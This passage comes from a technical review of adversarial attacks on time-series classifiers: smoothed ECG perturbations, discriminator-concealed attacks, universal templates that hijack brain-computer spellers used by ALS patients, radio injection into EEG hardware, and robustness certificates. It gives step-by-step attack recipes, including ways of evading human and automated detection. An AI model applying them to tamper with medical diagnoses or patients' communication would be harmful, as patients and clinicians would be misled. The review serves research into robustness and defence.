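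By the measure $s$, SGM produced the smoothest series of the attacks tested and BIM the roughest. Pialla and colleagues plotted one Beef series for which every attack had fooled the classifier. They could see the perturbation from each attack except SGM, although SGM's had the largest L2 norm. They asked nobody else to look, so this is one example judged by the people who designed SGM.

### Whether the original label still fits

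A smooth change could turn a series into a real member of another class, because classes often differ smoothly too. On a dataset of digits written in the air, SGM changed 82.9 per cent of the predictions, and the plotted digits looked the same. Most time series are harder to read than a digit, so Pialla and colleagues used 1-NN DTW as a substitute for a human reader on about 20 other datasets.

On most of these datasets, 1-NN DTW usually gave the changed series the same label as the original. On EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, it put every changed series into a single class. Pialla and colleagues conclude that the true class had changed on these three datasets, but that is hard to believe of every series. The perturbations may also have fooled 1-NN DTW, which is vulnerable to attack, or the changed series may have been on a different scale from the training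 series. On the other datasets, an unchanged label is only weak evidence that the true class stayed the same, because 1-NN DTW makes many mistakes of its own.

### Retraining on smooth perturbations

Adversarial training means retraining a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. For each of 128 datasets, Pialla and colleagues used SGM to perturb every training series, then trained InceptionTime on the original and perturbed series together. SGM's success rate on the test series fell on 122 datasets and stayed the same on the other six. The rate after adversarial training was zero on 72 of the 128 datasets.

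They suggest that SGM's strength, keeping its examples very close to the originals, also makes it easy for a network to learn to label both alike. But these zeros have the same limits as the zeros on Trace and Cricket. SGM has penalties instead of a fixed budget, so it also fails when switching a label would raise the penalties by more than it lowers the rest of the loss. Lowering $\alpha$, the weight on the size of the perturbation, made SGM more successful on the two datasets where Pialla and colleagues varied it. An attacker could do the same against a retrained network, or could use BIM, which they didn't test after retraining. They also don't report how retraining affected accuracy on unmodified series.

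### Smoothed electrocardiograms

Two clinicians took part in the experiments in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020), whereas Pialla and colleagues had no expert readers. The details here come from the preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019). The data were 8,528 recordings from a single pair of electrodes, each 9 to about 60 seconds long. The labels were normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke), other rhythm and noise. The target was a 13-layer convolutional network with an accuracy of about 88 per cent.

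PGD, a close relative of BIM, produced square waves that no heart could generate. The obvious remedy is to smooth the finished perturbation by replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, but this may also make the attack fail. In the six-step example, the perturbation was (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). Smoothing it with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ changes the four middle values to 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.

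Han and colleagues therefore made the smoothing part of the attack:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{1}{5}\big(K_1 * \theta + K_2 * \theta + \dots + K_5 * \theta\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of adjustable values, one per time step, and the asterisk stands for the weighted averaging. $K_1$ to $K_5$ are bell-shaped lists of 5 to 19 weights, and the longer lists spread their weights more evenly. The attack has three steps:

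1. Run PGD for 20 iterations on the recording and use the resulting perturbation as the first $\theta$.
2. Smooth $\theta$, add it to the recording, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, and move $\theta$ one step along its sign.
3. Clip $\theta$ to the limit and return to step 2, for 40 iterations in all.

The gradient passes through the averaging, so the attack keeps only changes that remain after smoothing. The weights in each list are positive and add up to 1, so the smoothed perturbation stays within the same limit as $\theta$.

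The attack changed the diagnosis of 74 per cent of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly, or roughly 550 of the about 850 recordings in the test set. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues accepted only "normal" as the new label, because a missed diagnosis is the more dangerous error. In 87.6 per cent of the cases where the attack succeeded, the altered recording could still fool the network after they added random noise to it and smoothed it again.

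The two clinicians were a general medical specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity. They compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and, on average, judged 246.5 pairs to show the same class. In a second test, they saw 100 pairs for each attack method and tried to pick out the altered recording in each pair. They were right 95 per cent of the time for PGD and 62 per cent for the smoothed attack.

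Someone who guesses on 100 pairs will nearly always score between 40 and 60. For the smoothed attack, the general specialist scored 59, which is compatible with guessing. The heart specialist scored 65, which is probably too high for guessing, so the smoothed perturbations were hard to see but not invisible to an expert. They would be harder to spot in practice, where a doctor has no original to compare with.

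Chen and colleagues attacked a different network on the same collection of recordings and tested more people. They showed 57 crowd workers an original and two altered versions, one made with their smoothness measure and one with the L2 norm. In 81 per cent of the comparisons, most workers judged the smooth version closer to the original. Three cardiologists then labelled a mix of 12 originals and 36 altered recordings. All three gave every altered recording the same label as its original, including those made with the L2 norm, which had small extra peaks. They took the irregularities for instrument noise and based their diagnoses on the intervals between heartbeats.

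### Trading damage for concealment

*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the smoothness term with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell altered series from originals. The discriminator trains first on easily recognised perturbations. Whenever it is right more than 90 per cent of the time, Sokerin and colleagues reduce the attack's step size by a fifth and train the discriminator further. Eight reductions take the step size from 0.03 to about 0.005.

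The discriminator then stays fixed, and the attack takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient of

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) - \alpha \log D(x),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss and $D(x)$ is the probability, according to the discriminator, that someone has altered the series. Lowering $D(x)$ from 0.9 to 0.1 raises $-\log D(x)$ from 0.11 to 2.30. Each step therefore tries to raise the classifier's error and lower the discriminator's suspicion together. A second version combines the two terms by their harmonic mean, which is low if either term is low, and has no weight $\alpha$ to tune.

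The measures of success use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found. Efficiency is $E = 1 - F_1$ for the classifier under attack, and concealability is $C = 1 - F_1$ for the discriminator. Their harmonic mean is the overall score:

$$S = \frac{2CE}{C+E}.$$

The table gives averages over six UCR datasets and four types of network. Plain iFGSM is the attack without a discriminator. If the discriminator saw only altered series, a concealability of 0.24 would mean that it recognised about 61 per cent of them, and 0.88 about 6 per cent.

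| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iFGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| iFGSM with discriminator, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| iFGSM with discriminator, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

The weighted sum lost 0.12 in efficiency and gained 0.64 in concealability, a much better trade-off than SGM's. Its overall score was higher than SGM's in 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset and network, equal in one and lower in five.

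The comparison is uneven, however, because the attack has white-box access to the discriminator that measures concealability and follows that discriminator's gradients, while SGM had no access to its own discriminator. A detector trained separately might recognise many of the concealed perturbations.

A high score also doesn't mean that a person would be fooled. On Coffee with a convolutional target, plain iFGSM, which does nothing to conceal its changes, reached the maximum overall score of 1.0, so that discriminator had missed every altered series. This version of iFGSM has no clipping, so 40 iterations with a step of 0.03 can move a value by 1.2, which is 12 times the budget Pialla and colleagues gave BIM. Sokerin and colleagues show plots in which the concealed series look more natural, but they ran no test with human readers.

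### Signals that nobody inspects

Much of this effort is unnecessary if no person looks at the signal. Nobody plots most readings from engines or electricity meters, and Han and colleagues point out that clinicians couldn't review the recordings from millions of wearable devices. Someone attacking such a system has no reason to choose SGM over GM, which changes more predictions.

A computer can look for the same artefacts, but this works better on smooth signals than on noisy ones. On the six-step curve, computing $s$ would be enough, since it rose from 0.0001 to 0.098. The same check would fail on a noisy signal. If the original values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their $s$ is about 6 × 0.5² = 1.5, and adding or subtracting 0.1 at random raises it only to 1.56. A sawtooth is therefore much more likely to reveal an attack on a heartbeat trace than on engine noise.

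Pialla and colleagues trained a small FCN to separate original from altered series. Its accuracy was 62.0 per cent for BIM and 54.5 per cent for SGM, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Smoothing made detection harder, but the network had difficulty detecting even BIM's sawtooth, perhaps because many of the datasets gave it very few series to learn from. Such a detector would be useless in practice. If 100 of 100,000 recordings were altered and it classified about 62 per cent of each kind correctly, it would flag 62 altered recordings and nearly 38,000 genuine ones.

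The discriminators of Sokerin and colleagues recognised plain iFGSM much more often, so the reply is somewhat convincing when the detector is good and the attacker doesn't know it. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can include it in the objective, as Sokerin and colleagues did. Concealment therefore still matters when no person looks at the data, but the attacker has to hide the perturbation from a particular network, and a smooth curve may not be the best way to do that.

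An insurer that disputes a claim can later have a cardiologist examine the stored recording, which would still show a sawtooth. The sawtooth might not count as evidence of tampering, though, because Chen and colleagues' cardiologists attributed such irregularities to the instrument.

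## Attacking a brain-computer speller with a fixed perturbation

FGSM, BIM and generators that compute a separate perturbation for each input need the complete series, so they can't alter a signal that is still being recorded. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a voice command. An attacker who records the whole command to design a perturbation is too late, because the command has already reached the phone.

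A universal perturbation, such as those Xie and colleagues made for speech, avoids this problem because the attacker computes it in advance and adds it unchanged to each new input. Zhang and colleagues built universal perturbations for brain-computer spellers, which let people type with their brain signals. Some patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, have no other way to communicate.

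### How a P300 speller chooses a letter

The speller shows 26 letters and 10 other symbols in a six-by-six grid. The user looks at one character while the rows and columns flash one at a time in random order. A flash of the chosen character produces a brief rise in scalp voltage, called the P300, typically 250 to 500 milliseconds later. For each flash, a classifier estimates the probability that the next 600 milliseconds of the signal contain a P300. The speller then outputs the character where the most probable row and column cross.

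A single P300 is hard to detect amid the brain's other activity, so the speller repeats the flashes. In the main dataset, each of the 12 rows and columns flashed 15 times, and each flash and the pause after it took 175 milliseconds. One character therefore took 12 × 15 × 0.175 = 31.5 seconds.

The classifier that Zhang and colleagues attacked combines the electrodes' signals into a few channels in which the P300 stands out, measures how these channels vary together, and converts the result into a probability by logistic regression. It is not a neural network, but every step has a gradient, so an attacker can use the same gradient methods on it.

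### One template for 36 characters

The attack tries to make the classifier detect a P300 after flashes that the user ignored. Let $x_i$ be the training recordings that follow such flashes, and $p(x_i)$ the probability of a P300 according to the classifier. The template starts as the sum

$$\tilde{P} = \sum_i \frac{\nabla_x\, p(x_i)}{\|\nabla_x\, p(x_i)\|_2}.$$

Each term is the direction in which a small change to one recording raises the probability fastest. Dividing by the length gives every recording equal weight. (The printed formula uses the gradient of the loss and lacks a minus sign, so following it literally would make a P300 less likely.) Zhang and colleagues then smoothed the sum, cut it to 350 milliseconds and scaled it to a chosen size.

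The attacker needs only one template per user to target any of the 36 characters, because they choose the character by timing when they add the template. To make the speller output Z, the attacker adds the template whenever Z's row or column flashes.

The main dataset has two participants, with 64 electrodes and 100 test characters each. The table gives the percentage of characters for which the speller output the user's choice and the percentage for which it output the attacker's, averaged over all 36 characters the attacker could choose.

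| Participant | Repeats | User's character, no attack | User's character, random noise | User's character, attack | Attacker's character, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64 | 65 | 7 | 83 |
| A | 15 | 91 | 92 | 4 | 95 |
| B | 5 | 79 | 79 | 11 | 71 |
| B | 15 | 93 | 91 | 5 | 91 |

Even under a perfect attack, the user's accuracy would be 1/36, or 2.8 per cent, because the attacker's target character sometimes matches the user's. More repeats help the user but also the attacker, because each repeat adds the template again.

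Zhang and colleagues measure the perturbation's size as a signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels, the perturbation is typically a tenth the size of the signal. With 15 repeats, the ratio while the template was present was 21.0 decibels for participant A and 25.6 for participant B, so the perturbation was about 9 per cent of the signal's size for A and 5 per cent for B. In the scaled data, it typically changed a value by about 0.055 standard deviations, roughly half the largest change BIM could make in the UCR experiments.

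Random noise of the same size had almost no effect because it has no consistent direction. In a linear classifier with $D$ input values, a perturbation in the best direction typically shifts the score about $\sqrt{D}$ times as far as random noise of equal L2 norm. The template covers 64 channels and 84 time steps, or 5,376 values, so the factor would be about 73. The real factor is smaller because the classifier is not linear and Zhang and colleagues also smoothed the noise.

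### Eight patients

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on recordings from eight ALS patients, and the results varied greatly between patients. Each patient had 14 test characters, with 10 repeats. The last column shows the results when the attacker built the template on the original classifier and used it against another one, which shares the first processing step but doesn't measure how channels vary together. All figures are percentages.

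| Patient | User's character, no attack | User's character, attack | Attacker's character | Attacker's character, other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 10 | 74 | 24 |
| 3 | 100 | 53 | 17 | 15 |
| 4 | 100 | 45 | 22 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 86 | 60 |
| 6 | 93 | 21 | 44 | 31 |
| 7 | 100 | 3 | 96 | 53 |
| 8 | 100 | 98 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | 96 | 30 | 55 | 38 |

The attack failed completely on patient 8. Without any attack, the attacker's score would average 2.8 per cent across the 36 possible target characters, because every output matches exactly one of them. The template was about as large relative to the signal as the other patients' templates, so its size doesn't explain the failure.

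One possible cause is that the best direction differed between recordings. If the best directions for two recordings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best shared template of length 1 is about (0.71, 0.71), which works 71 per cent as well on each. If the directions are opposite, they cancel. A separate gradient attack on each recording would be useless against a live speller, but it would show whether patient 8's classifier was robust or the fixed template was just weak.

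### A speller based on flicker

A second kind of speller gives each of 40 characters its own flicker frequency, from 8 to 15.8 hertz. When the user looks at a character, the brain signal oscillates at the same frequency, and the speller outputs the character whose reference waves correlate best with the signal. The attacker needs a separate template for each character. For example, the template for a 13-hertz character contains a faint 13-hertz wave.

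Zhang and colleagues selected the eight people with the best accuracy from a dataset of 35. They built the templates from 40 recordings per person and tested them on the other 200. With a perturbation about 5 to 6 per cent as large as the signal, the speller output the attacker's character 80 per cent of the time on average. The rate rounded to 100 per cent for three people, but was only 58 per cent for person 3 and 17 per cent for person 25.

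They attribute this resistance to individual differences, but their transfer experiment suggests that the classifier was the cause. They tested the same templates on a refined version of the speller's method that compares several frequency bands. The attacker's success rose to 92 per cent for person 3 and 90 per cent for person 25, and the average rose to 97 per cent. Transfer usually weakens an attack, but these templates worked better on the new classifier than on the one they were made for.

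The refined method was also more accurate under ordinary interference. A wave of random phase at one of the 40 frequencies lowered the original method's accuracy by about 20 points and the refined method's by about 6. Robustness to random interference therefore did not reliably predict robustness to the attack.

### Universal perturbations for convolutional networks

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked three convolutional networks, EEGNet, DeepCNN and ShallowCNN. They used three public datasets of electroencephalograms (EEG), the signals that the spellers also use:

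- P300 has eight participants, who watched for one target image among six.
- ERN has 26 participants and records the brain's reaction to good or bad feedback from a computer.
- Motor imagery has nine participants, who imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue.

Their method, total loss minimisation, treats the perturbation $v$ as the only adjustable quantity and looks for the one that does most damage on average:

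$$\min_v\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i+v) \quad\text{with}\quad \|v\|_\infty \le 0.2 .$$

Here $p_{y_i}$ is the probability of the label that the network first predicted. An older method from image research instead goes through the recordings one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a recording, the method adds the smallest further change that works, then trims the total back to the limit.

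The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, in per cent. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same person's recordings. For the last column, they added the same perturbation to every electrode.

| Dataset | Network | No attack | Random noise | Older method | Total loss | Total loss, same on all electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79 | 79 | 51 | 50 | 66 |
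| P300 | DeepCNN | 78 | 78 | 51 | 50 | 72 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 75 | 74 | 62 | 51 | 72 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 73 | 64 | 51 | 50 | 58 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 65 | 65 | 55 | 52 | 59 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 68 | 67 | 57 | 53 | 61 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 61 | 48 | 29 | 25 | 37 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 50 | 47 | 35 | 26 | 51 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 74 | 68 | 29 | 25 | 74 |

Total loss minimisation brought most networks' accuracy close to 50 per cent with two classes and 25 per cent with four, which is what a network would get by giving every input the same label. A linear classifier illustrates why a fixed perturbation tends not to lower accuracy further. Adding $v$ changes the score of every series by the same amount, $\sum_t w_t v_t$. This can push one class across the boundary, but it moves the other class further from it. BIM perturbs each series in its own direction, which is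 how it could apparently flip every prediction on Ham.

EEGNet's ordinary accuracy on P300 fell to 17 per cent because the network labelled almost everything as a target, and only about one in six images was one. In separate targeted attacks, between 83 and 100 per cent of recordings received the label that Liu and colleagues had chosen.

The version with one waveform for all electrodes failed against DeepCNN and ShallowCNN on motor imagery, where even random noise did more harm. Liu and colleagues still call this version effective, without mentioning the exceptions. It probably failed because these networks rely on differences between electrodes. If a network subtracts one electrode's signal from another's, anything added equally to both cancels out.

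These perturbations were about 7 to 19 per cent of the signal, proportionally larger than those of Zhang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report smaller values, but these match a variant with an extra penalty on perturbation size. By those values, total loss minimisation produced a smaller perturbation than the older method in eight of nine cases, compared with five without the penalty.

### When the attacker knows less

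Both attacks assume that the attacker knows when a recording starts. For the P300 speller, the attacker must also know which row or column is flashing, and the order changes every time. When Zhang and colleagues added the P300 template late, the attacker's success fell rapidly and the user's accuracy recovered. Templates for the flicker speller still worked fairly well when delayed, since a shifted wave has the same frequency.

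Liu and colleagues relaxed this assumption by training small templates, covering only some electrodes and time steps, at random positions. They added each one at 30 random positions in every test recording. The templates still worked, though less well as they became shorter or covered fewer electrodes. Against a P300 speller, such a template could disrupt typing, but it couldn't by itself select the attacker's letter, because that requires the classifier to respond differently to the letter's row and column than to the other ten rows and columns.

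Knowledge of the user matters because P300 spellers use a classifier calibrated for each person, according to *A Flash Group Creation Algorithm for P300 Brain–Computer Interface Integration*. A P300 template that Zhang and colleagues built for one patient had almost no effect on another patient's classifier, but flicker templates usually transferred between people.

Liu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They trained networks on all participants but one, built the perturbation from the same people's recordings, and tested it on the person left out. Balanced accuracy fell to 50 or 25 per cent in all nine combinations of dataset and network. But the attacker had access to the exact network in use, so the results show that a perturbation can work on a new person without showing that it works on that person's own classifier.

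An attacker without access to the network can train a substitute. Liu and colleagues trained the substitute on the same data as the target, which favours the attacker. The perturbations reduced balanced accuracy on P300 and ERN to between 50 and 55 per cent when the networks were trained on many people, but transfer was unreliable when they were trained on one person. For example, EEGNet's perturbation lowered DeepCNN's accuracy on motor imagery only from 50 to 49 per cent.

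Attackers may be able to learn about a classifier more easily if developers build private systems on shared public models. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies how an attacker can use a public EEG encoder to attack a private model without querying it.

### Reaching the signal by radio

Zhang and Liu and their colleagues added their perturbations to archived recordings. To do this to a working speller, an attacker would need access to the data between the electrodes and the classifier. Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) showed in *Brain-Hack* that the attacker may not need to break into the software. They transmitted radio signals that the EEG hardware picked up as false brain waves. The method worked on three types of device, and in one test it let them make a virtual keyboard enter any character they wanted.

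In *E-MagDiP*, Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh (2026) used radio to protect privacy by adding random noise to the signals of three unmodified commercial headsets. Ten people wore one of these headsets one to four metres from the transmitter. The noise averaged 28.8 microvolts with the radio, compared with 21.5 without it, and showed no clear trend with distance.

These experiments show that access to the signal path is easier to get than it seemed in 2020, but they don't reproduce the P300 attack. The noise in E-MagDiP was random, and random noise barely affected Zhang and colleagues' spellers. False brain waves can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation, so they don't have to exploit a weakness in the classifier. A P300 template also has a different waveform for each electrode, while a single transmitter sends one waveform to all of them. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this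 when they applied the same perturbation to every electrode, which made the attack much weaker. A flicker speller is easier to attack by radio, because a simple wave at the right frequency may be enough and the timing matters less.

Several countermeasures target how the perturbation is delivered. Kalupahana and colleagues list three from earlier papers on radio attacks: shielding, electrodes with built-in amplifiers, and circuits that reject any signal that reaches all electrodes equally. They also list changing the flicker frequencies often, which would make a prepared template point to the wrong character. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the timing of the flashes in the P300 speller, but warn that an attack trained to work at any position might get around this.

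Recent tests leave it largely unclear whether more robust classifiers can resist fixed templates. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) concentrates on FGSM and PGD, which compute a new perturbation for each recording. If the test attacks were strong enough, a classifier that resists them within a given size limit should also resist a fixed template within that limit. But a template delivered by radio can exceed the limit when nobody is looking at the signal.

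## Statistical limits on perturbations and proofs of robustness

A limit on the change at each time step fits time series poorly. Suppose a heartbeat consists of a single peak, (0, 0, 3, 0, 0). If the recorder starts one step earlier, the series becomes (0, 0, 0, 3, 0). The L2 norm of this change is √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.24, although the heartbeat is the same. If the peak instead drops from 3 to 2.7, the L2 norm of the change is only 0.3. But if doctors diagnose a disease from peaks below 2.8, this smaller change alters the true label.

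Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, found series from different classes of the ChlorineConcentration dataset within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 changes each of a series' 166 values by 0.3, so its perturbation has an L2 norm of about 3.9. That is large enough to change the true class, but it doesn't prove that FGSM does so, because FGSM may move the series in a direction that doesn't change the class.

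### Holding the statistics close to the original

Belkhouja and Doppa's attack, TSA-STAT, limits the change in summary statistics of the series instead of the change in each value. A changed series $x'$ must satisfy

$$|S_i(x') - S_i(x)| \le \epsilon_i$$

for every chosen statistic $S_i$. With several channels, the limit applies to each channel. They began with nine candidates and dropped those that the attack could not keep close to the original. The final set was the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). The root mean square adds little, because its square is always the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

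TSA-STAT produces the changed series with a polynomial of degree one or two:

$$x'_t = a_{0,t} + a_{1,t}\,x_t + a_{2,t}\,x_t^2 .$$

Every time step has its own coefficients. With $a_0$ = (0.2, 0.2, 0, −0.2), $a_1$ = (1, 0.9, 1.1, 1) and $a_2$ = 0, the series (0, 3, 1, 0) becomes (0.2, 2.9, 1.1, −0.2). The second value, for example, is 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9. The table compares this change with three others.

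| Series | Mean | Standard deviation | L2 distance from the original | DTW distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 1, 0), original | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 2.9, 1.1, −0.2), polynomial | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| (0.2, 3.2, 1.2, 0.2), all values raised | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0, 0, 3, 1), one step later | 1.00 | 1.22 | 3.74 | 1.00 |
| (3, 0, 0, 1), reordered | 1.00 | 1.22 | 4.47 | 3.32 |

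The last row shows a weakness of the statistical limit. None of the chosen statistics depends on the order of the values, so a heartbeat with its values shuffled would satisfy the limit. Autocorrelation, which does depend on order, was among the nine candidates but not in the final set.

Belkhouja and Doppa also state a theorem that polynomial transformations can produce adversarial examples that additive perturbations can't. This is false for a single series, because any changed series $x'$ equals $x$ plus the perturbation $x' - x$. Polynomials do have an advantage over a fixed perturbation when one transformation has to work on many series, because the change they make depends on the input. In their tests of such universal attacks on WISDM, a dataset of phone accelerometer readings, polynomials of degree one or more did better than a fixed perturbation, and degrees above two brought no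 significant gain.

### The optimisation and its results

The attack is targeted. Let $Z_y$ be the network's raw score for class $y$, and $t$ the target class. TSA-STAT looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\max\Big(\max_{y \ne t} Z_y(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -20\Big) + \sum_i |S_i(x') - S_i(x)| .$$

The first term falls as the target class pulls ahead of its closest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches 20. The attack then works as follows:

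1. Start with random coefficients and compute the changed series.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients and take a small step against it.
3. Stop when the loss is below 0.1, or after 5,000 steps, and keep the coefficients with the lowest loss.

The second term penalizes changes in the statistics but does not cap them. Taken literally, the stopping rule would accept a lead of 20 together with a total change of 20 in the statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa checked part of WISDM and found that the statistics did stay within their limits.

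On WISDM and HAPT, another dataset of human movement, the attack reached its target in at least 70 per cent of attempts in most settings. Examples made on a convolutional network also fooled an LSTM in 89 per cent of cases on CBF and 80 per cent on synthetic_control, but in under 6 per cent on CharacterTrajectories, all without querying the LSTM. On CBF and synthetic_control, which are both simulated, BIM limited to changes of 0.1 had lowered ResNet's accuracy by only 14 and 6 points respectively. The networks differ, but the looser limit on the transferred examples probably explains much of the gap between the two attacks.

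Belkhouja and Doppa trained networks on examples from FGSM and PGD and showed that TSA-STAT still fooled most of them. They argue that this training would have protected the networks if the older attacks were stronger. That doesn't follow, because training on changes below 0.4 per step need not prepare a network for larger changes of a different kind. They did not compare TSA-STAT with FGSM and PGD at equal perturbation sizes. On ChlorineConcentration, TSA-STAT did no better than FGSM. In a more direct white-box comparison, TSA-STAT succeeded more often than the GATN of Karim and colleagues.

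### Deriving a certificate from noise

The same paper also offers a certificate, or proof of robustness, for individual predictions. The certificate builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a series and outputs the most common label. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

As a simple example, suppose a series has one value, 0.13, and the classifier outputs "high" for positive values and "low" for the rest. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ = 0.1 to copies of the series, the classifier outputs "high" for about 90 per cent of them.

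1. An attacker adds $m$ to the series, which moves the centre of the noisy copies by $m$. The Rényi divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is then $\alpha m^2 / 2\sigma^2$ between the old and new copies. The order $\alpha$ is a positive number that we may choose.
2. The classifier sees only the noisy copies, so its labels can't be easier to tell apart than the copies themselves. The divergence between the old and new shares of labels is therefore at most $\alpha m^2 / 2\sigma^2$.
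3. For the majority to change, "low" must rise from 10 to at least 50 per cent. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest shares before the attack, any change of winner requires a divergence of at least

$$B_\alpha = -\ln\!\left(1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_1^{1-\alpha} + p_2^{1-\alpha}\big)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right).$$

4. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 1.5, which is close to the best choice, $B_\alpha$ is 0.80. The majority therefore can't change while $1.5\,m^2/2\sigma^2$ is below 0.80, or $|m| < 1.03\,\sigma$ = 0.103.

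*Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the standard formula for the certified radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Here the radius is 1.28 × 0.1 = 0.128, which is correct but slightly cautious, since the majority changes at −0.13.

For a longer series with noise covariance $\Sigma$ and perturbation $\delta$, the condition in step 4 becomes

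$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta < B_\alpha .$$

Belkhouja and Doppa's printed theorem has $\Sigma$ where it should have $\Sigma^{-1}$. In the one-value example, the printed formula gives a certified limit of 1.03/σ = 10.3 instead of 1.03σ = 0.103, but a change of −0.14 is enough to flip the majority. If the shares stay the same, the certified limit should grow with the noise, but the printed formula makes it shrink. Belkhouja and Doppa report that about 28 per cent of WISDM's test series have a certified limit of at least 1. If their experiments used the printed formula, these limits do not prove robustness.

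### What the certificate covers

Even the corrected certificate covers less than the paper claims. The paper says the certificate guarantees the same label for every series whose mean is within the limit, whatever else has changed. Most older UCR series have a mean of exactly 0 after z-normalisation, so if that were true, a certificate for one of them would mean that the classifier gives all the others the same label.

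The proof supports only the narrower claim that adding a constant to each channel leaves the majority label under noise unchanged. If the noise is independent and of equal size at every step, the argument covers any perturbation with a small enough L2 norm (below 1.03σ in the example). But this is an ordinary Euclidean limit, the kind the paper set out to replace. The proposed extension to other statistics also fails, because adding a constant doesn't change the standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, and so can't yield limits for them.

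The paper gives no confidence level, although it estimates the shares of labels from at most 5,000 noisy copies. If 4,500 of 5,000 copies are "high", a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the true share is about 89.3 per cent. Using this bound in the standard formula lowers the certified limit only slightly, from 1.28σ to 1.24σ, and gives the certificate a known probability of being wrong. When all the copies agree, the algorithm certifies the shift it has just tried, which is a test rather than a proof.

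*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies detectors of unusual stretches in a signal and states the probability explicitly. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the allowed chance of error, no series within a given DTW distance changes the decision. Others have adapted smoothing to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of a signal has to move and how far. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) uses this version as a possible countermeasure to its own attack. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) keeps the standard smoothing method and tries to improve it by combining several predictions from one network.

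### DTW distance as the limit

In the table above, delaying the series by one step gave an L2 distance of 3.74 but a DTW distance of only 1. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, therefore use DTW to measure the size of a change. The L2 distance compares the series step by step, which is one of the possible DTW alignments, so the DTW distance is never larger. A DTW limit therefore allows every change within an L2 limit of the same size, and more.

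Finding the alignment with the smallest distance at every iteration of an attack would be slow, so Belkhouja and colleagues' method, DTW-AR, picks one random alignment at the start and keeps it. The distance along this alignment can't be smaller than the DTW distance, so keeping it below the limit also keeps the DTW distance below the limit. The computation per iteration grows with the length of the series instead of its square. DTW-AR minimises the sum of two terms, one for reaching the target label and one equal to half the distance along the random alignment minus half the step-by-step distance. The subtraction steers the attack towards series that are close by DTW but far by L2. Extreme alignments, which pair a few time steps of one series with many of the other, gave results that no longer resembled the original, so the researchers excluded them.

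Their main result is a white-box success rate of 100 per cent on five multivariate datasets, for every input and every target label. One of the five is AtrialFibrillation, on which Harford and colleagues had found only one adversarial example for FCN with their usual target class. This study used a different network, which had an accuracy of only 40 per cent. Examples made on the convolutional network fooled an LSTM 65 to 98 per cent of the time. Results varied more on the rest of the multivariate archive, and some success rates were 50 per cent or lower.

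How much this success means depends on whether series that are close by DTW belong to the same class. Belkhouja and colleagues support this assumption with a map of synthetic_control in which DTW separates the classes better than L2 does. But in their appendix, 1-NN DTW was right only 56 per cent of the time on Epilepsy, compared with 95 per cent for the convolutional network, so the nearest training series by DTW was often from the wrong class. Heartbeats are also difficult, because the cardiologists whom Chen and colleagues consulted based their diagnoses on the intervals between beats, and DTW may ignore changes in those intervals.

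### Realistic noise in a particle accelerator

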